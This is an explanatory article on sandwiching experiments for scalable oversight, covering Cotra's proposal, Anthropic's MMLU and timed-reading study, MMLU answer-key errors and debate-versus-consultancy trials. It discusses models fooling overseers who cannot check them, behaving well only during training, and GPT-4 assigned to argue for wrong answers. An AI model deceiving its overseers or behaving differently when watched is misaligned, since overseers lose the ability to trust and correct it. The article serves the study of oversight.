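# When language models first outperformed their overseers in sandwiching experiments

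## What a sandwiching test is and how an overseer can be outmatched

A sandwiching experiment tests whether people can supervise an AI model that is better than they are at some task. The researchers choose a task on which the model's ability falls between that of non-experts and that of experts, which gives the design its name. The non-experts supervise the model and try to get reliable answers from it, and the experts mark the result. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in March 2021.

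A sandwiching test needs a model that outperforms its overseer. In 2021 and 2022 that was hard to arrange, so several early experiments handicapped the overseer, either by hiding a text or by allowing too little time to read it. Models have improved greatly since then, and these handicaps have become less necessary. When they stopped being necessary depends equally on the task and on what someone means by "better than the overseer".

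### The oversight problem

Developers train chat models partly on human judgement, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. When they can't, training rewards whatever looks good to them, and a confident mistake may score as well as a correct answer.

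In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) use "scalable oversight" to mean supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance, whether through labels, reward signals or critiques. Researchers had proposed many methods by then but had tested few of them, because people could still check models directly on most tasks and elaborate oversight wasn't worth the effort.

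If the overseers in an experiment are the best judges available and the model fools them, nobody will notice. A sandwiching experiment avoids this problem by keeping better judges in reserve to check the overseers' answers.

### Cotra's proposal

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) started from GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3's training text included a vast amount about symptoms and remedies, and Cotra suspected that the model could give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would. By default it didn't, because it was trained to continue text, and a question about an illness tended to produce the kind of reply a random internet user might have written. Cotra asked how people who understand less about illness than GPT-3 could get the best advice it could give, and how they could tell they had it.

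Cotra used "narrowly superhuman" to mean only better than some large group of people in one domain, such as the users of a forum or the crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. She did not suggest that GPT-3 knew more medicine than doctors could use or check, and the design depends on doctors being able to judge the result.

Cotra also excluded tasks that a computer can score. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, plays better than any human, but the rules of Go determine who won, and that signal was enough to train it. She wanted "fuzzy" tasks such as giving advice, summarising or writing stories, where no formula can separate good answers from bad ones and training has to rely on human judgement.

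In her recipe, researchers first train a model on demonstrations and feedback from experts, which shows what the model can do under good supervision. They then try to match that performance with a procedure that people without the expertise can carry out. In one of her examples, software engineers train a model to write short functions that solve simple puzzles, and people who can't program then have to match the engineers' result. In another, the model answers long questions in physics or economics, and the second set of supervisors know very little about the field. In a third, the model translates between English and French, and the overseers are fluent in one of the languages and have, at worst, only a dictionary for the other.

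The open question was how the non-experts would manage this. Cotra guessed at some combination of models that explain technical terms or fetch and summarise papers, ways of splitting a problem among many people, explanations in simpler language, and better training for the human workers.

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a protocol with three parties. The experts have the skill to oversee the task and try in good faith to do so. The model has most or all of the necessary knowledge, but nobody can count on it to apply it when asked. The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but they lack something crucial, so without help they cannot reliably perform it or oversee a model that does. During the experiment they may not get help from the experts or use anything the experts have already written. In the medical case, they cannot ask a clinician or look the answer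 up in the medical literature.

The protocol has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust the model, or how they question it, until they are satisfied. Experts then compare the outcome with what their own careful supervision would have produced. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the exercise. They want a method that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, because outside the laboratory there may be no experts to report a failure.

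Few experiments have followed the full protocol. A common shortcut replaces the experts with an answer key, which makes marking quick and cheap. Bowman and colleagues accept that a key does not show how well the model would have done under an expert's supervision. Below, "expert reference" means either the experts or the answer key.

### Debate and consultancy

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is one of two arrangements for helping an overseer that recur throughout this literature. Two copies of a model (or two people) argue for opposing answers, or one criticises the other's answer. A judge who knows less than either of them then decides. The hope is that a false argument has a weak point, and that an opponent with an incentive to find it will show it to the judge. The full method trains the debaters against each other, and Bowman and colleagues note that prompting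 can only approximate it.

Consultancy is the baseline for debate. A single consultant argues for one answer, unopposed. In the usual experiment, the consultant defends the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, so a judge who always believes the consultant will be right 50% of the time. Any score above that comes from the judge's own knowledge or from flaws in the consultant's case. If judges do better with a debate than with a consultant, the opposing argument has helped.

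Both arrangements deliberately produce arguments for wrong answers, because this is the safest way to find out whether a form of help is useful. If an adviser raises the judge's accuracy when the adviser is right but lowers it just as much when the adviser is wrong, it has only made the judge more likely to follow its advice.

### Where the gap comes from

An overseer can be worse than a model for four quite different reasons, and published results do not always keep them apart.

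The easiest way to set up an outmatched overseer is to hide information, so that the model sees a document and the overseer doesn't. The essay *automation collapse* describes a version of this for automated research. One group of people checks answers using extra context, and the test is whether models can reach the same results with feedback from people who lack that context.

In an invented example, a reader answers questions about a short story, each with two possible answers. She gets 90% right with the story in front of her and 50% without it, which is the score expected from guessing. The experimenter created this 40-point difference by withholding the story. It does not depend on the reader's intelligence, and no AI model is involved yet.

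Now add a model that reads the story and scores 75%. It beats the reader without the story by 25 points, and a headline could truthfully announce that the model outperformed its overseer. But it is 15 points worse than the same reader with the book open. The observed gap is the sum of two parts:

observed gap = (model − reader with the story) + (reader with the story − reader without it)

25 = (75 − 90) + (90 − 50)

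The first bracket is the real capability gap, and here it is negative. If a later model scores 95%, the observed gap grows to 45 points, of which 5 come from capability and 40 still come from the missing story. Only the first bracket shows whether AI has overtaken the person. Calculating it requires people's score with the full material and adequate time, so that is the number to look for in any sandwiching result.

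A time limit also handicaps the overseer, but it leaves them some access to the text. Suppose the story takes forty minutes to read and the experimenter allows ten. The reader skims, finds a few relevant passages and scores 65%. The handicap is now 25 points, and the model, at 75%, leads by 10. Time limits are somewhat more realistic than hidden texts, since real overseers are busy and nobody will read every line that many models write. But the overseer's disadvantage is still a lack of time, which money or more staff could relieve.

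A third option replaces the human overseer with a weaker language model, which is advised by a stronger one. This needs no hidden text, and it lets researchers try an idea in hours that would take weeks with human participants. The gap in ability between the two models can be real, but the results leave open whether a person would have been fooled in the same places. If the stronger model is honest and more accurate, the weaker one's best policy is to copy its answers without any oversight, so the experimenter usually has to supply a reason for distrust, such as by instructing the adviser to defend a wrong answer.

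The remaining case is a real difference in knowledge or skill, where the overseer has the same material as the model and as much time as the job reasonably needs but still does worse. Cotra's examples of non-programmers and of laypeople given a physics answer fit this case. The size of the gap depends on whom the experimenter recruits, so a result of this kind should always name the group. A model may outperform people who have never studied physics years before it outperforms physicists.

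The source of the gap affects what kind of help will work. A reader who lacks the story can learn a good deal from one well-chosen quotation because she understands every word of it, but a layperson who lacks the physics may learn nothing from reading the decisive equation. A debate that closes the first kind of gap may therefore do much less to close the second. One advantage of information hiding is that the expert reference is easy to obtain, since any careful reader with the text can serve as the expert.

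### Three meanings of "outperform"

Even when the gap is real, "the model outperformed its overseer" may mean that the model solves more of the problems, that it is better at finding errors in solutions, or that the overseer can no longer judge the model's answers correctly. The worry about oversight concerns the third meaning, which does not follow from the other two.

People can supervise a model that solves problems much better than they do, as long as they can reliably check its answers. Suppose people with pencil and paper have to find two whole numbers, both greater than one, whose product is 8,051. Most will need a long time, and many will give up. If they are told that the numbers are 83 and 97, they can check the answer with a minute of multiplication. If people solve 10 of 100 such puzzles in the time allowed and a model solves 95, the model's solving accuracy is 85 percentage points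 higher, but the people's judging accuracy can still be close to 100%.

Cotra relied on the same asymmetry when she wrote that good outcomes are usually easier to recognise than to produce. Her nearest precedent was a language model that Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained on human feedback in 2020 to summarise Reddit posts. Its summaries were better than the posters' own, but Cotra pointed out that the model hardly went beyond what the human raters could evaluate. She thought AlphaGo Zero had probably surpassed people at both playing and judging moves, since top players could not reliably recognise some of its moves as good.

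Finding errors is an intermediate case. Suppose 40 of 100 programs contain a bug, and a human reviewer working alone finds 20 of the bugs while a model finds 32. If the model's bug reports include inputs on which the programs fail, the reviewer can run the programs on those inputs and may well confirm all 32. The model's superiority as a critic has then improved the oversight. This is the best case for methods such as debate. It depends on the overseer being able to check a criticism that she could not have thought of, and it doesn't help with the 8 bugs that the model also missed.

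An overseer can also be better than the model at solving questions but still fail to judge its answers well. Suppose a person answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a model answers 70, and the model gives the same wrong answers as the person on the 20 questions she misses. If she judges by her own beliefs, she will approve 20 of the model's 30 mistakes. Comparing their solving accuracy won't reveal that they share these misconceptions.

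Judging accuracy can also be misleading. If a model is right 90 times in 100, an overseer who approves every answer without reading it has a judging accuracy of 90% but catches none of the 10 errors. The measure is much more informative when the overseer chooses between one right and one wrong answer, so that guessing yields 50%, or when the experiment also reports the share of wrong answers she caught. As models improve, their errors become rarer and may well become harder to spot.

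Easy checking also has limits, because a check covers only the properties the checker has in mind, which can leave out a lot on fuzzy tasks. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who commented on Cotra's post, has used the example of a design for a fusion power generator. The buyer can easily test whether the machine produces power but may never think to ask whether somebody could turn it into a bomb.

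### Was 2021 too early?

Cotra argued for starting immediately with existing models. Engineers generally learn by building prototypes, and she thought it much safer to run into the serious problems of supervision while models were still too weak to do catastrophic harm and researchers had time to study what went wrong. She also expected early work to teach researchers practical details they would need to know, such as how to choose and train human judges, phrase questions for them and combine their answers, which might decide whether a method worked.

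She conceded, however, that the more ambitious projects, including sandwiching, might not yet be possible. Models might be too weak to help human evaluators meaningfully, hold a useful debate, or exceed what people could recognise and verify. In that case, she recommended continuing with ordinary human-feedback projects and watching for when models surpassed people's ability to evaluate them, which she thought could happen within a couple of years. She was fairly confident that models could produce better answers than some groups of people, but much less confident that those answers could exceed the same people's ability to judge them.

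Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, read the draft before publication and left long comments. Hubinger doubted that researchers should focus on useful tasks. He argued that getting GPT-3 to give good medical advice would take a lot of engineering specific to medicine, most of which would teach nobody anything about alignment. He would rather have researchers try to make GPT-3 answer truthfully. Cotra replied that the interesting part was getting a model to be better than people at something, and that a project on honesty could easily end up correcting mistakes that humans notice without help. Hubinger said he had not considered that and found it made the proposal more convincing, though he still expected a lot of useless product engineering.

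Yudkowsky's objection is more fundamental, because it concerns what a successful experiment would prove. Cotra had written that if a method works for overseers at several levels of ability, there is no particular reason to expect it to fail when models go from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. Yudkowsky answered that such a result depends on conditions that researchers ought to list. For example, the model in the experiment may have been too weak to model human psychology in detail, the training may have applied only a little pressure towards answers that please the overseer, or the test questions may have resembled the training questions. With a more capable system, any of these conditions could stop holding, and the method might then fail with no experts left who could tell.

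The published post discusses a related worry, that a model might behave well only while it is in training. Cotra admitted that her projects were not designed to expose this, but argued that milder forms of the behaviour would probably appear first in weaker models, and that people already working on oversight would be well placed to study them. This is a reasonable defence of doing the experiments, but it does not really answer Yudkowsky's point about how far their results extend. That point applies even more strongly to experiments in which the gap between model and overseer came from a hidden text.

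Wentworth put 80% on the prediction that, without major conceptual progress, nobody would solve the sandwiching problem in a way that carries over between domains. His evidence was that people have faced the problem for centuries. For example, when a business owner who knows no law hires a lawyer who doesn't know the business, the contract usually comes out worse than one written by an owner who understands both. Cotra was less certain because so few people had worked on the problem yet, and thought it could be anywhere from pretty easy to very hard.

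Settling any of this required an experiment, but in November 2022, twenty months after sandwiching was proposed, Bowman and colleagues still described it as untested. They were unsure whether any existing combination of task and model met its requirements, and they ran an experiment at Anthropic largely to find out.

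## Exam questions: GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues took one of their two sets of questions from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam that developers commonly use to compare language models. Researchers have published MMLU scores for several groups of people and for many models since GPT-3. These scores show roughly when models overtook people, and how much the date depends on which group the models are compared with.

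### The exam and its human baselines

MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gets 25% right. Students collected the 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). One question, which few people outside medicine could answer without guessing, describes a man with low blood calcium after thyroid surgery and asks which damaged blood vessel caused it.

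Mechanical Turk workers with no special training scored 34.5%. The paper's main text has one sentence about them and leaves out how many took part, how long they had and what they earned.

The figure for experts, 89.8%, is an estimate, since no panel of specialists sat the exam. Hendrycks and colleagues looked up how well a test-taker at the 95th percentile does on the exams that supplied the questions (about 87% for medical licensing) and made "an educated guess" where they couldn't find out. The average therefore represents a group of people near the top of their fields, each answering only the questions in their own subject. Any one person would almost certainly do much worse across all 57 subjects, though a good specialist might do better in one of them.

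GPT-3 already outscored the crowdworkers when the exam came out. It scored 43.9% when the researchers put five sample questions with answers before each new one, and about 37.7% without them. Its scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, and it was below expert level in every subject. Its confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy. Asked how many chromosomes a human body cell contains, GPT-3 chose 23, which is the number of pairs, with 97.5% confidence. An overseer who half remembers the number 23 from school could easily approve that answer.

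By December 2021 DeepMind's model Gopher had reached 60%, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021). This already exceeded a forecast of 57.1% for June 2022, though it was still 30 points below the expert estimate. A model's score now fell within the wide gap between ordinary people and experts, as a sandwiching experiment requires.

### The experiment at Anthropic

The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be helpful in conversation. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each of two tasks and paid them at least $20 an hour. Bowman and colleagues used results from four people per task. Each participant first answered 100 questions with the assistant's help and then a different 100 alone, without web search or any other resource.

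One group worked on MMLU with no time limit. The other group answered questions from QuALITY, a dataset that tests close reading of stories about 5,000 words long. Reading a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but the researchers allowed five minutes per question. The assistant had the whole text in its conversation, and participants could scroll through the text, search it and ask the assistant about it.

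Participants chatted with the assistant in one pane and entered an answer and a confidence level in another. A reset button cleared the assistant's memory of the conversation, which was useful because the assistant tended to stick to its mistakes. The researchers warned participants that the assistant alone would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right, and said they wanted to know whether people could reach 80 or 90% with its help.

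Participants saw the correct answer after responding to each question. This departs from the sandwiching protocol, but the researchers did it so that participants could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. It probably didn't raise the scores much, as participants improved by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of their assisted work.

For comparison, the researchers also tested the model alone in several ways. In the most elaborate test, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, a scoring model trained on human preferences picked the best attempt, and the assistant answered based on it. The weighted votes in the table combine the four participants' answers and give more weight to the more confident participants.

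| Who answered | MMLU | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided person | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Unaided people, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with five sample questions | 61.9% | not tested |
| Model, best of 20 reasoning attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

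On both tasks, people using the assistant scored about 10 points higher than the best version of the model alone. They scored higher than people working unaided by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on timed reading. Because people answered different questions with and without help, differences in question difficulty may account for a small part of these gains.

The MMLU participants learned to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They often asked for definitions before mentioning the question, or turned each of the four options into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between. One participant had to identify the kind of legal restriction that a clause in a property deed represented. After asking the assistant to define the four options, the participant reset the chat and asked which one fitted, and the assistant answered correctly.

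The readers had a better way of checking, which was to ask the assistant for a quotation and then search the story for it. Even when the assistant paraphrased, it often mentioned a name or an object they could look up. This worked less well for questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, where the assistant tended to make things up.

This difference shows up in how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Access to the assistant raised average confidence from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on reading. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 17 points to 7 on reading but grew from 6 to 12 on MMLU. The MMLU participants' pooled answers reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of 100 questions, and 19% of those answers were wrong.

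One of their failures was on a question about a 1939 experiment on leadership styles, in which groups under authoritarian leaders did the most work. In one conversation, the assistant said the democratic group was the most productive. In another, it denied that authoritarian leadership had produced the most work and credited a "participative" style, which wasn't among the options. The participant chose "democratic". The two replies disagreed, but someone who didn't know the experiment couldn't tell which parts were false.

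### Was the assistant better than its overseers?

On MMLU, the plain model and the average participant both scored 57.2%. The model outscored the average participant only with more elaborate prompting, by 4.7 points with five sample questions and by 8.4 points with the best of 20 attempts.

It is debatable which of these comparisons is fairest. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so showing the model some answers too seems reasonable, and Bowman and colleagues give this as a reason for including the five-example version. But choosing the best of 20 attempts is a form of pooling. Its closest human counterpart is the weighted vote of four people, which scored 66.0% against the model's 65.6%, a tie on a test of 100 questions. A single person's score on a sample that small has a standard error of about five points, so even the model's 8.4-point lead over individuals is not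 very secure.

The lead also depends on the researchers' decision to exclude two participants. One of the five MMLU participants scored 84% unaided, far above the other four, above every version of the model, and above the others' pooled score with the assistant's help. One of the five readers scored 89% under the five-minute limit. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but based on their other dealings with the two, they concluded that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

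They had a sensible reason to exclude these two participants, who apparently lacked very little that the model could provide. But removing people because they beat the model makes it more likely that the model will beat those who remain, which the paper lists as a limitation. If the MMLU participant had stayed in, the unaided average would have been 62.6%, above the plain model and the five-example version and 3 points below the best of 20. If the other participant had stayed in, the readers' average would have been 56.7%, cutting the plain model's lead from 10.6 points to 2.5.

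The reading task had a clearer winner, but this was due to the clock. People who read these stories without a time limit and pooled their answers had scored 93.5%. If that score stands for readers with adequate time, the best model's lead divides as follows:

observed gap = (model − untimed readers) + (untimed readers − timed readers)

18.3 = (66.9 − 93.5) + (93.5 − 48.6)

The real capability gap was therefore about −27 points, and the time limit contributed 45 points in the other direction. A single untimed reader would probably score somewhat below 93.5%, but the difference is very unlikely to be close to 27 points.

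In the first sandwiching experiment, the assistant was not clearly better than its overseers. On MMLU, where the researchers hid nothing, it was about as good as they were, and it was useful because it knew different things. Pooling four people's answers raised the score from 57.2% to 66.0%, while giving one person the assistant raised it to 75.4%. This is good evidence that people can get reliable answers from an unreliable partner of similar ability. It is much weaker evidence about whether they can supervise a model that knows more than they do on nearly every question.

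### Which non-experts?

Bowman and colleagues wrote that the expert estimate was the only human score on MMLU they knew of. They had evidently overlooked the crowdworkers in the original MMLU paper, who scored 34.5%, 23 points below the average for Bowman's own participants.

Both groups count as non-experts, but the difference between them is larger than it looks because random guessing alone would score about 25%. If people know some of the answers and guess the rest at random, a score of 34.5% means knowing about 13% of the answers, and 57.2% means knowing about 43%. On the same assumption, the participant who scored 84% knew about 79%.

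Hendrycks and colleagues report too little about the crowdworkers to explain the gap with confidence. The Surge participants were a small group chosen and trained by specialists in this kind of work, and the researchers thought all of them made a serious effort. People on Mechanical Turk may have known less or spent less time on each question. The difference matters in a sandwiching experiment because an overseer's lack of effort is a separate problem from a lack of knowledge.

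Models passed non-experts more than a year later if the comparison group is the Surge participants rather than the crowdworkers. GPT-3 outscored the crowdworkers in 2020, but it would have scored 13 points below the average Surge participant. Gopher beat that average in December 2021, though only by 3 points and on a different sample of questions. Neither model would have matched the four participants' pooled vote.

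### GPT-4, Gemini and the expert estimate

GPT-4's results settled most of these arguments about non-experts. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) reports that the model scored 86.4% on MMLU when shown five sample questions, compared with 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Four months after the Anthropic paper, a model working alone scored 11 points higher than a person with Anthropic's assistant, and slightly higher than the participant the researchers had excluded for being too good. The best earlier system in OpenAI's comparison, Google's Flan-PaLM, had scored 75.2%, almost exactly the same as a person with the assistant.

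OpenAI also compared GPT-4 with people who had sat real exams. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test-takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. The MMLU expert estimate mostly assumes someone in the top 5%, so it makes sense that GPT-4 fell slightly short of it.

In December 2023, Google announced that its largest model, Gemini Ultra, was the first to reach human-expert performance on MMLU. *Gemini* (2023) reports a score of 90.04%, 0.24 percentage points above the expert estimate. That difference is about 34 of the 14,079 test questions.

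The result depended on an unusual way of questioning the model. Gemini Ultra wrote out its reasoning 32 times for each question. If enough attempts agreed, the majority answer counted; otherwise, the model gave its most likely answer without written reasoning. Google set the required level of agreement for each model using a separate set of questions. Without the agreement rule, the 32 attempts scored only 85.0%, and a single answer without reasoning scored 84.0%. In the ordinary test with five sample questions, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4.

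Microsoft soon showed that the older model, GPT-4, could do the same. In *Steering at the Frontier*, published on 12 December 2023, its researchers raised GPT-4's score from 86.4% to 90.10% without further training. They combined the answers from many differently prompted calls to the model with answers from simpler prompts, and used the model's confidence in each candidate to choose between them. Microsoft reported that the work took a couple of days. The method needed confidence scores that OpenAI did not yet offer to the public, so ordinary users could not have repeated it.

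By September 2024 models no longer needed such methods. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the first of the reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. An early version, o1-preview, scored 92.3% with one attempt per question, and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, scored 88.0%. (o1 also passed specialists on graduate-level science questions, a much harder test.)

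The table compares human scores with those of models that exceeded them. The human scores in the Anthropic experiment come from 100 questions, whereas the models answered far more, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Human reference on MMLU | Score | Model above it | Date of the model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 34.5% | GPT-3, 43.9% | September 2020 |
| Average Surge participant | 57.2% | Gopher, 60% | December 2021 |
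| Four Surge participants, pooled | 66.0% | GPT-3.5, 70.0% | March 2023 at the latest |
| Surge participant with Anthropic's assistant | 75.4% | GPT-4, 86.4% | March 2023 |
| Participant left out of the results | 84% | GPT-4, 86.4% | March 2023 |
| Expert estimate | 89.8% | Gemini Ultra, 90.04%, using 32 attempts | December 2023 |
| Expert estimate | 89.8% | o1-preview, 92.3%, using one attempt | September 2024 |

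Better prompting added about 6 points for GPT-3, 8 for Anthropic's assistant, 6 for Gemini Ultra and 4 for GPT-4. Between Gopher and GPT-4 the best scores rose by nearly two points a month, so gains of this size moved a crossing date by two to five months. Progress was slower near the top of the scale, and the nine-month gap between the last two rows is due to whether the model made many attempts or one.

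People's scores also depend on how they are tested. The Surge participants had no books, no internet, and no extra pay for correct answers. Researchers have put much more work into getting the best MMLU performance out of models than out of people.

### Errors in the answer key

Gemini Ultra's 0.24-point lead over the expert estimate is small, and many of the answers in MMLU's key are wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error, about 27 times Gemini Ultra's lead.

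Some questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. Others have two right answers or none, or leave out necessary information. For example, an econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. In college chemistry, the students sometimes made copying errors that turned part of a question into option A and dropped option D. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions checked.

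Such errors can change which model appears better. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on the full set of virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the questions without errors. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B moved from sixteenth place to joint first when the flawed questions were excluded.

Errors in MMLU also bias the comparison with experts against models. The expert estimate comes largely from real exam results, marked with the examiners' own keys, so mistakes students made when copying the questions into MMLU would not lower it. But a model loses points whenever it gives the right answer and MMLU's key has a wrong one.

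A rough calculation shows that the faulty questions could change the date of the crossing. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the full set. If it matched the answer key on a quarter of the faulty questions, as random guessing would, its accuracy on the sound questions was (86.4 − 1.6) / 93.5, or about 90.7%. That is above the expert estimate and would move the crossing from December 2023 back to March 2023. If it matched the key on half of the faulty questions, its accuracy on the sound ones was 88.9%, which is below the expert estimate, and the crossing stays in December.

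A model that has memorised a faulty answer key can match it more often than chance. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, which they take as possible evidence that the models had seen the questions and answers in training. Hendrycks and colleagues had looked for memorisation in 2020 and found no sign of it in GPT-3, but by 2024 the exam had been online for four years. Memorisation would make a model look closer to the experts than it is, while faulty questions it hasn't memorised would do the opposite, and a published score isn't enough to work out the net effect.

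The finished o1 was much better than o1-preview at competition mathematics and programming, but scored 1.5 points lower on MMLU, at 90.8%. At scores this high, a large share of a model's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the answer key. o1-preview disagreed with the key on 7.7% of the questions. If it matched the key on between a quarter and a half of the faulty questions, between 40% and 65% of its disagreements were on faulty questions. An experimenter who used MMLU to grade people supervising o1-preview would often have penalised them for accepting a correct answer.

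## Reading comprehension: judges who were not allowed to read the story

MMLU mostly tests what people already know, and an experimenter has little control over that. In a reading comprehension test, the experimenter decides who gets to read the text. Several early debate experiments therefore used QuALITY, the dataset that also supplied the stories for Anthropic's five-minute reading test.

### How QuALITY was built

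Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) designed *QuALITY* to have questions that people could not reliably answer by skimming. Its 381 texts average about 5,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Most are science fiction stories, largely from the 1950s to the 1970s, and most of the rest are articles from the magazine Slate. Twenty-two freelance writers read the texts and wrote questions about them, each with four possible answers. One of the easier questions is whether a character called Russell most fears disappointment, losing his mind, being lost and alone, or living forever.

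Two groups of Mechanical Turk workers then tested every question. One group read the whole text with no time limit. Their votes, together with the writer's own answer, determined the answer key, and the researchers dropped questions that most of these readers found ambiguous or unanswerable. Five workers from the other group also attempted each question. They saw the question first, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five seconds to choose an answer. If most of them got it wrong, the question went into the hard subset and its writer earned a bonus. Of the 6,737 questions in the finished dataset, 3,360 are in the hard subset.

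These questions are hard for someone in a hurry but much easier for a careful reader. To measure human performance, the researchers had three new people answer each of 367 questions. Their majority vote matched the answer key on 93.5% of the questions (97.0% of the easy ones and 89.1% of the hard ones).

The best early model scored 55.4%. Most language models at the time could take in only a few hundred words, so this one answered from extracts that another program had picked out. On the *QuALITY* leaderboard, a version of the same model that saw only the question and the four answers scored 43.3%, just 12 points lower. Guessing would score about 25%, so the wording of the answers gives quite a few clues about which one is correct.

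A careful reader therefore scored 38 points higher than the model and did not need its help. To study oversight with these questions, researchers had to stop the overseer from reading the story properly.

### Debates under a time limit

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports the earliest of these experiments, which limited the judges' time. The researchers paid 14 freelance writers to play the part of the AI. The writers read the stories and argued for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations from the story. A writer earned 10 cents when a judge accepted an argument for a correct answer and 50 cents for a wrong one, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

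The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers. They had 90 seconds with the story, the quotations and the two opposing arguments. For comparison, they judged other questions with the story and quotations but no arguments, or with the story alone.

Quotations improved the judges' accuracy, but adding arguments did not. In the largest group of questions, about half the total, judges chose correctly 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations added, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges who replied said they distrusted the arguments and had ignored them.

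One possible reason was that the two writers never answered each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They also chose the better half of a group of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgment.

Reading arguments didn't help the judges either. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.8% for those who also read the arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. These differences are small enough to be chance. The researchers then changed the scoring so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. The share of wrong answers fell to between 13% and 14%, whether or not the judges had read any arguments.

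These are fair tests of whether debate helps a hurried reader, but weaker tests of whether it helps someone who can't check the facts. The judges could search the story themselves, which gave them a source they could trust completely, and reading the arguments left them less time to use it. The time limit may not have hindered judges much in the second experiment, since the better judges in a pilot typically needed about two minutes with the story after reading the arguments.

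### Judges who never saw the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not read the story at all and learned about it only from what the debaters wrote and quoted. The stories are obscure and fictional, so general knowledge was almost no help, and in 91% of debates the judge began with between 45% and 55% confidence in each answer.

The debaters were again human. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so a debater could choose misleading passages but not invent them. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either ended the debate or asked for another round.

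The judge's score was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked to continue. A judge who stops at once and reports 50% scores −1. One who becomes certain of the right answer scores close to 0, minus a small charge for each extra round, while one who is confidently wrong loses heavily. The formula rewards judges for reporting what they actually believe, and for stopping when another round is unlikely to teach them much.

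Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies, where one person argued unopposed. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The debates were also a third shorter. The average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story, but *L-Eval* (2023), a later collection of tests for long texts, reported that extracted paragraphs were enough to answer most QuALITY questions, so an opponent who can find the right paragraph can often settle the question.

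In the consultancies, nobody had a reason to find that paragraph. Consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence from the consultant.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, too close to show that either was better. GPT-4 was a poor debater, and about a third of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was even worse at lying. When it was a consultant, judges chose the right answer 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong one, but only 74% of the time if it argued for the right one. Its lies were clumsy enough to give judges a strong clue, while its honest arguments always left some doubt because judges knew it might be lying.

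The comparison is less controlled than a randomised experiment. The researchers added consultancy only in June 2023 and GPT-4 in July, after months of human debates, and the group of participants changed during the study. The average judge's score was −0.89 in the human debates but below −1 in the other three conditions, where judges would have scored higher on average by reporting 50% at the start and stopping.

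In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models did all the arguing, and people still judged better with a debate. The main debater was GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model, which wasn't given the story, picked the one it rated most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds and 900 words in total, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

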